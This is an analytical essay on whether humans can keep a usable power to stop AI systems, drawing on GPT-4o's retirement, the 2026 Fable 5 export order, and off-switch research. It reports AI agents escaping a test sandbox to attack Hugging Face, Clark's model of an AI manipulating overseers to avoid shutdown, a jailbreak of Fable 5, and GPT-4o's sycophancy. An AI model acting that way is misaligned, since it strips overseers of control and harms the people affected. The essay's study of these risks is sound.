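OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. Many users loved its warm, encouraging manner. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI trained updates to the model on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one update because it flattered users excessively. Doctors also linked the model to delusions in some users.

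On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests and petitions appeared within hours, and OpenAI reversed the decision within a day, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 12 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o was again available by default to all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

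In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the protest's hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 13 percent expressed practical dependence. One person who used the model as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment, and 6 percent both. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments in Japanese, including one from a user who had cried all morning.

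The posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. The figures therefore suggest why the protesters objected, but not how many ChatGPT users depended on GPT-4o. Lai also argues that anger at losing the choice of model turned individual complaints into a collective protest. If so, part of the resistance to stopping GPT-4o came from how OpenAI did it.

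OpenAI then limited GPT-4o without removing it. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In October, in a public question session dominated by questions about GPT-4o, Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. He promised to keep it for paying adults.

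That promise lasted about three months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and support for creative work, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that share at about 100,000 people, while The Decoder thought it could be hundreds of thousands.

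The Decoder also reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models, a reason the company did not give publicly. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. A petition to bring the model back reached 21,900 signatures, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

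The second withdrawal succeeded partly because withdrawing the model had become less disruptive. OpenAI had limited access to paying users in August, most of them had since moved to newer models, and the rest had two weeks' notice. Evidence of harm had also accumulated. Dependence can fall if people have an acceptable replacement and time to adopt it, unlike in the invented example, where it grows steadily.

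OpenAI took six months to retire GPT-4o after first trying to do it in a day, and a company facing an emergency might not have six months. The people most at risk from the model may also have been among those most at risk from its removal. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and a former therapist feared that the retirement would lead to suicides. The first attempt, in August 2025, was also not a clean test of the power to stop a model, because OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade. Users might have protested less if it had told them that the old model was dangerous.

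A replacement can work well and still not satisfy people who are attached to the original. After studying 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, Wu concluded that users do not necessarily see a newer version as a replacement for an older one. So even a fallback that can keep a business running cannot easily substitute for something that people regard as a friend.

OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers after February, and some users tried to use that access to build copies. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save the model was still going in October. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Publishing them would end OpenAI's power to stop GPT-4o, because anyone could then run it. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*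 that in November users were also objecting to the planned retirement of that much later model.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had used a different override right two years earlier. A non-profit controlled the company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day.

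Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the right to remove Altman, but its decision lasted only five days. A law firm that later reviewed the decision found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although it did not think Altman's conduct had required his removal.

OpenAI's employees and its largest investor, Microsoft, were able to reverse the board's removal of Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had committed about 13 billion dollars to the company. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed them, which made the threat to leave credible. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars.

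Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman, but he later signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and neither could win over the staff. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's board was like the buyer in Hart's coal mine example, who owns the mine but cannot find anyone else to run it. Like Kerr, the board acted in secret. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said they had not warned Altman because they expected him to undermine them. Kerr's secrecy worked because Fraser was waiting in another room and had to last only an afternoon. OpenAI's directors had no successor the employees would accept, and they gave the employees little explanation.

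The board was dismissing a person, not stopping an AI system, and employees might react differently to an order to switch off a model that had plainly gone wrong. But they could defeat that order in the same way if most of them thought the danger was exaggerated and another company offered to hire them to continue the work. The directors would still have the legal right to give the order, but few employees would be left to carry it out.

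OpenAI has since changed its governance. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025 the company completed a restructuring after negotiating terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent of the new business at the time, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can require the business to halt the release of a model.

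These terms make the legal power clearer and apply it to AI systems rather than to executives. Halting a release also avoids much of the problem of dependence, because customers do not rely on an unreleased model. But the Foundation and the business began with almost the same directors. The terms also strengthen the board's authority, which was not what failed in 2023, without stopping employees from leaving or investors from helping them.

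### An AI system that accepts being stopped

So far the resistance has come from people, but researchers have also asked whether an AI system would have a reason to avoid being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, describes a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The person knows whether the action is good and can allow it or switch the robot off.

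Let *u* be the value of the action to the person, and let being off be worth zero. Acting immediately is worth the average of *u*. Waiting for the person to decide is worth the average of whichever is larger, *u* or zero, because a rational person will allow good actions and block bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting immediately or switching off. If the robot is unsure whether *u* is positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, so it has a reason to leave its off switch working.

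The robot treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something bad, so it does not need a separate rule telling it to obey. Researchers had earlier tried to make a robot indifferent to its off switch, but at best they made it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

But people make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10, and the person decides wrongly with some fixed probability. The table uses these invented values.

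| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which the robot should act without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is 95 percent confident that it is right should therefore ignore a person who is wrong one time in ten. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) develops this point and stresses that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational.

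The main objection, which follows from the last row, is that the robot has less reason to accept being stopped as it becomes more certain of what people want. That is harmless if it has learned correctly. But a robot that is certain of the wrong goal also has no reason to wait, and that is when people most need the switch. The argument also assumes that designers can build a system whose objective is what people want, including what they have not managed to express.

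Dependence can also keep people from switching off a robot that never resists its off switch. The game gives being off a value of zero. If people depend on the robot so much that stopping it does *c* units of harm, being off is worth −*c*, and a rational person will allow any action that does less harm than that. With *c* at 38, the person would allow an action that does 30 units of harm, and the robot would be right to accept the decision.

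### An AI system that gains from an unused override

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI system with settled goals, meaning that it does not expect people to teach it anything about those goals or to catch its mistakes. For such a system, an override is only a risk that someone will interrupt its work.

Clark distinguishes people's capacity to intervene, which means having a working switch, from their propensity to use it. If *v* is the probability that they intervene and *L* is the loss to the system's goal when they do, the expected loss is *vL*. The system can therefore reduce its expected loss without disabling the switch, by making people less likely to use it.

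Whether this is worth attempting depends on the costs. Clark compares complying, becoming indispensable, influencing people and removing their power. In an invented example, the goal is worth 100, *v* is 0.1 and *L* is 50, so the expected loss is 5. The system tries to become indispensable, at a cost of 0.5. It has a 0.5 chance of reducing the expected loss by 3 and a 0.01 chance of provoking an intervention that would cost it 60. Compared with complying, it gains

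0.5 × 3 − 0.5 − 0.01 × (60 − 5) = 0.45.

Removing the people who could intervene would save the full 5. But if those people supply electricity, hardware and other inputs worth 40 to the goal, the system would lose a net 35 even if it were certain to succeed in removing them. In this example, the system does better by making itself needed than by attacking anyone.

A system that values human welfare may still have an incentive to discourage its overseers from stopping it. Killing everyone would defeat its purpose, but discouraging a few overseers might not. Clark assumes that about 20,000 people at AI laboratories and regulators hold the override, out of a world population of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 people in a million. If the system simply adds up everyone's welfare, even the complete loss of the overseers' welfare would barely change the total. If it also values its goal about as much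 as humanity's total welfare, manipulating the overseers is worthwhile for the system when this advances the goal by more than about 2.5 parts in a million.

This result depends on what counts as welfare. If being governed without real control harms everyone, it no longer matters that there are few overseers. Their number also doesn't matter if manipulating even one person is forbidden outright. Clark accepts that his argument fails on both views, but replies that developers tend to train systems on the parts of welfare they can measure, and that control over one's government is hard to measure.

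The assumption of settled goals is easier to challenge. Even a system that is certain of its goal benefits from its overseers' attention if it expects them to catch some of its errors. Clark concedes that nobody knows how common settled goals are in practice, and that nobody has tested the part of the assumption about competence. His argument also doesn't cover systems that do not rank every pair of outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed such systems as a way to build AI that does not resist shutdown.

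Even where its assumptions hold, Clark's argument shows that a system has an incentive, not that it will act on it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that agents with randomly chosen desires would be only weakly biased toward the kinds of behaviour that such arguments predict. Clark's comparison also covers only one round, and nobody has measured its costs and probabilities. A system that people already trust has little to gain, because they are unlikely to stop it anyway.

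People may not use an off switch because they have watched the system closely and have good reason to trust it, or because the system has distorted what they see. Clark calls the first case trust and the second capture. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out whether the people who control the switch had accurate information, and whether they would still be willing to use it if that information changed.

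An AI system can become indispensable without scheming to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o's users did oppose its retirement, and training on their preferences is enough to explain why. Companies also have commercial reasons to make products that customers cannot do without, so dependence would probably grow even if Clark were wrong about AI systems. His point that indispensability fails when people build substitutes applies in either case.

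## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it obeyed within hours by switching the models off for everyone. But lawyers doubted that the government had the authority to give the order.

### From release to return

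Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organizations that defend computer networks could use it. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block help with cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

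Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on the Friday. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to a customer's lawsuit, described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. Its older models stayed online.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's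 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No American law requires the government to approve an AI model before its release.

When Anthropic announced the return, it committed to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. In June the two sides had no agreed threshold for withdrawing a model.

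### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department uses these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. But the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

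The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the ban nevertheless covered foreign nationals from every country, and that the department did not explain which military-intelligence use it feared. The letter also cited a statute that fits the ban better, one that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

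Both provisions concern exports, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Rozenshtein considers whether the government might have meant to control the model's weights, its answers, or any access to it.

The weights are the easiest to classify, because sending them abroad would plainly be an export. But Anthropic's users never receive the weights, so a ban on sharing them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem.

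Export rules apply more plausibly to a model's dangerous answers. The rules cover "information necessary" to develop or use controlled goods, and instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. But the letter named two whole models and did not single out any kind of answer.

That leaves access to the running model, which export controls have not traditionally covered. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which probably would not have been necessary if they already applied. The rules treat the "release" of a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department stated in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. People who use Fable 5 see its answers but not its code or weights.

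The department could reply that users can copy a model through distillation, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. Someone can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make giving a foreigner access to a model an export. The comparison is good, but it would be weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than reconstruction.

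Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but he was writing the day before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The Review's judgement is better founded, because the letter left out the argument about dangerous answers, which might have avoided the problem of access.

### Last resort or overreaction

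David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, gave the government's account. As Rozenshtein summarizes it, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, and officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, so the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. Sacks thought the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and he accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

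Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, it complained that it had received only verbal evidence. It considered the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and noted that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. The statement does not mention an earlier request to withdraw Fable 5.

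Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the danger. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party, but anyone with the Amazon report could check its claim about other models. The government did not publish comparable evidence for its view.

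Whether the order was a last resort is harder to judge. If the talks began after the public release, they lasted at most three days, which would be little time to exhaust the alternatives. Even so, that would be a long time to leave a serious weapon available to the public. Anthropic's new classifier shows that a repair was possible within weeks. Either the order made Anthropic take the report seriously, or more patient negotiation could have achieved the same repair without it.

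Some commentators suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Reports also suggested that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to Perez, OpenAI delayed the release under protest. The government was therefore not concerned only about Anthropic, although it gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

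Anthropic supported a stop power in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. Anthropic wanted Congress to create that power, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter containing twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic. They also asked who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria.

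Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued the government. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform". Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days before the withdrawal, so either businesses can come to depend on a model very quickly or Legion overstated its reliance.

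The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for an injunction to stop. A short halt can easily end before a court rules on whether it was lawful, so the next company to receive such a letter may face the same uncertainty.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it by contacting the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, and said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He added that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences.

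That answer did not address whether the department had followed a separate process, including public notice, that the law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. The four members had also asked about this in June. An exemption from the process for ordinary licences would not by itself settle whether the separate process was required.

Criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the government making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the department's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler doubted that more regulation would bring more security, but he also described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for the whole government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step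 toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

### The order and the Australian dismissal

The order and Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam in 1975 were both sudden, and both provoked disputes about legitimacy, but on different grounds. The section of the Australian Constitution on dismissing ministers sets no conditions, so Kerr's critics had to rely mainly on an unwritten convention. Export law gives officials a lot of discretion, but it also defines exports, releases and prohibited uses, so Anthropic's defenders could argue that the government had gone beyond the law's text.

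Kerr gave no warning because Whitlam could have asked the Queen to remove him. Anthropic had no comparable power over the commerce secretary, so the government had less reason to surprise it. Still, a warning might have given Anthropic time to go to court, and a public one might have drawn attackers to the jailbreak. According to Sacks, officials did warn Anthropic privately. The 90 minutes that Legion described gave the company enough time to obey but hardly enough to repair the model or argue its case.

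Both targets obeyed at once, even though they thought the decision was wrong. The government needed only one company to cooperate, and that company ran the models on servers it could control and faced penalties if it refused. Stopping the models also caused unusually little disruption for users. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they had had little time to come to rely on it and could go back to older models. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would be a much harder test of obedience.

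The aftermath was calmer in 2026. Labor isolated Kerr for years, whereas Anthropic promised closer cooperation with the government less than three weeks after the order. Both sides wanted a quick settlement because Anthropic was losing the use of its best models and the government risked damaging confidence in the American AI industry. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

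The order is very weak evidence about whether a stop power can survive long disuse, because the Commerce Department had issued other export control letters in recent years, although it put this one to a new use. Kerr's dismissal of a prime minister, by contrast, had no precedent at the federal level. The order does show that a government without a power designed for AI can improvise one. Anthropic obeyed, but the order may have been legally invalid. Canada's power to disallow provincial laws has nearly the opposite problem, since it is probably valid but no cabinet is willing to use it.

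### The effect on other developers

Kessler expected the order to influence other companies. Ten days before it, the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Perez notes that its terms expressly do not authorize mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

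The power can deter developers even if the government never uses it again. The June order removed much of the doubt that the government would act, and a developer that expects an export letter may treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is consistent with this, but the company already had voluntary agreements with the government, so the threat may not have caused the delay.

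The effect also depends on how developers interpret the order. If they think Anthropic refused to fix a serious weakness, they have a reason to cooperate. If they think the government withdrew a well-protected model over a minor jailbreak, they may conclude that good safeguards will not protect them either. They would then have less reason to invest in safeguards and more reason to stay on good terms with officials.

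### The EU's stop button and power of recall

Unlike American export law, the European Union's AI Act contains provisions written specifically for stopping AI systems. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that their overseers can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a halt in a safe state. The article does not give regulators the power to order a stop. Perez points out that the requirement rarely settles who has the authority to press the button and on what grounds, how to recognize a safe state, or who answers for the harm if everyone hesitates too long.

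The duties for high-risk systems, which include the best-known legal requirement for an AI stop button, were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a company with a general-purpose model, such as Fable 5, comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a company that does not carry them out. Under the Act's timetable, this power became available on 2 August 2026.

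The Commission's power addresses some of Anthropic's complaints about the American order. The law explicitly allows a regulator to have a model withdrawn, so nobody has to argue that using a chatbot is an export. But the procedure may be too slow for an emergency, and "serious" risk still leaves room for the kind of disagreement that divided Anthropic and the US government. The power is also too new for disuse to have weakened it.

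### Britain's rejected emergency power

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), supported by Labour and Conservative MPs, would let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" over AI in data centres if the AI could cause large-scale harm. According to Computer Weekly, data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give them as much notice of a shutdown as possible and a chance to object. They could resume only after taking steps to prevent a repeat.

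In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, calling them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (ITPro, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

The government rejected the idea in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a repost of a BBC report, the government said that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a British ban against attackers abroad, but a weaker one to the amendment on data centres, because halting a system that runs in Britain could stop that system from doing further damage even if copies kept running in other countries.

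A week earlier, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The response would include finding out what had gone wrong and containing the danger, but he did not announce a power to order a shutdown.

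Later that month the British government proposed a clause on foreign AI firms. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models, and penalize companies that refuse. It could apply to a foreign developer if a British energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objects that such a broad power was getting very little scrutiny. Better information would help ministers decide when a system is dangerous, but the power to inspect and test a system is different from the power to stop it.

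Britain also has to consider how foreign developers might respond. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. She attributes the British delays to regulation and argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. That dependence also lets foreign governments stop systems that British users rely on. The order of 12 June cut off Fable 5 in Britain without a decision by a British minister.

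### Perez's survey of laws and incidents

Perez examined forty laws, standards and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully specifies how parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. South Korea provides for an "emergency shutdown" of some automated services. The United States has no federal power designed for stopping AI, though members of Congress proposed one in July 2026. State laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks.

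Restarting the models was an important part of the American case. Anthropic repaired the classifier, government researchers tested it, and the models returned in stages. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit how to restart it. In June, Anthropic and the government had to work out the conditions for a return while the models were offline.

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful system, Perez also studied about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different companies independently classified each incident, following rules he fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents for analysis and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them.

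Where a stop would have been possible, the study found that what was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical capacity to stop the system for physical harms and AI agents. New legal powers might therefore help with many harms from misinformation or unfair decisions, but engineers may first have to build a way to stop an agent that acts across several computers.

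Records of harmful incidents leave out systems that people stopped before they did any harm, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that people failed to stop four out of five dangerous systems. The percentage implies about 970 incidents without a stop and 243 with one. If people had prevented, say, another 1,000 incidents by stopping a system early, the share without a stop would fall to 44 percent. In some cases there is also little to stop, such as when a chatbot gives one piece of bad advice that causes harm long after the conversation has ended.

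Using language models to classify the incidents adds another uncertainty. Using two models from different companies reduced the influence of either one's quirks, and fixing the rules in advance made it harder to adjust them to fit a preferred result. But if a news report describes the harm and leaves out how it ended, both models may make the same mistake, and their agreement would not reveal it. The figure is more useful as a sign that reported incidents often end without a recorded stop than as an estimate of how often people could have prevented harm.

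### Powers that nobody had created

For governments, the usual problem seems to be that they never had a stop power, not that it faded. Most of the instruments in Perez's survey contain no binding stopping requirement, and the EU's power of recall dates only from August 2026. A power has to exist for some time before its holder can lose the skill or willingness to use it. But the incident study cannot rule out fading in particular cases. Someone who had the authority and the technical means but had grown reluctant to use them would fit neither of the two main explanations Perez reports.

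Developers, by contrast, can usually stop models that run on their own computers, but they may not know that a stop is needed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

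Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had the right to halt its own test, and no law or convention prevented it from doing so, but until then it did not know its agents were responsible.

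## Ways to keep a stop power usable

A stop power can fail because its holder is afraid to use it, is unable to carry it out, learns of the emergency too late, or would hurt too many people by using it. Lawmakers, regulators and engineers have found partial remedies for each of these problems. Some are centuries old, and in 2026 developers began applying several of them to AI.

### Graduated measures

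In *The American Commonwealth* (1888), the British historian James Bryce compared impeachment to a hundred-ton gun, which needs elaborate machinery to aim, a huge charge to fire and a big target to hit. He thought its weight made it "unfit for ordinary use". When Bryce wrote, the House of Representatives had impeached only one president, Andrew Johnson, whom the Senate acquitted by a single vote. The House has impeached presidents three times since, and the Senate acquitted them each time.

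Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite saw the same problem in business regulation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they argued that if a regulator's only sanction is drastic, using it will rarely be politically possible, and that firms can work this out. Suppose a breach gains a firm 1 unit and closure would cost it 99. The deterrence threshold is 1 percent, so closure does not deter if the regulator would use it for only one such breach in 200. A fine of 4 has a threshold of 20 percent, so it deters if the regulator imposes it for half of all breaches.

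Ayres and Braithwaite recommended graduated measures. The regulator starts with persuasion and, if the firm does not comply, moves up through warning letters, fines and prosecution to suspending and finally revoking the firm's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the drastic sanction because firms respond more readily to a polite request when they know what could follow.

The European Union added a milder sanction after finding its heaviest one almost unusable. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets governments suspend the votes of a member that persistently breaks the union's basic values, but all the other members must first agree that it has done so. José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, called this the "nuclear option" in 2012. Since 2021, a qualified majority of governments has also been able to freeze EU money if a member's breaches of the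 rule of law threaten the union's budget. In December 2022 governments froze about 6.3 billion euros for Hungary, whose votes they had never suspended. Hungary then let about a billion euros of it lapse at the end of 2024 without meeting all the conditions. A government or company that can bear a mild sanction may accept it and not change its behavior.

AI systems are well suited to graduated measures because engineers can restrict them in many ways short of a shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. The product also blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue.

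Escalating step by step takes time, however, and an AI agent may do its damage in minutes, so the holder of the stop power needs permission to skip the lower steps. The holder may also never move beyond those steps. A regulator that answers three serious breaches with three warning letters has passed up three chances to revoke the licence, and firms will conclude that it is unlikely to do so.

### Regular practice

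The holder of a stop power can learn from drills when learning from real emergencies isn't possible. Drills also help the holder stay skilled, reveal broken equipment, and give the holder less reason to use the power just to avoid losing it.

Finance has some of the most detailed requirements. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm in the EU must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Its plans for dealing with disruption must include a policy for using this kill function, and it must test those plans every year. It must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

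The American firm Knight Capital lacked such preparation when its trading system failed in August 2012. It had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began sending a flood of unintended orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, most of it because of orders sent within 45 minutes.

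American stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day and again if it falls 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. An earlier version halted trading in October 1997. The breakers then went unused for more than 22 years, but they worked on 9 March 2020 and three more times that month. A fall in the index triggers them automatically, so no one had to decide to use them. In 2022 the exchanges made permanent a rule requiring certain trading firms to join an industry-wide test at least once a year.

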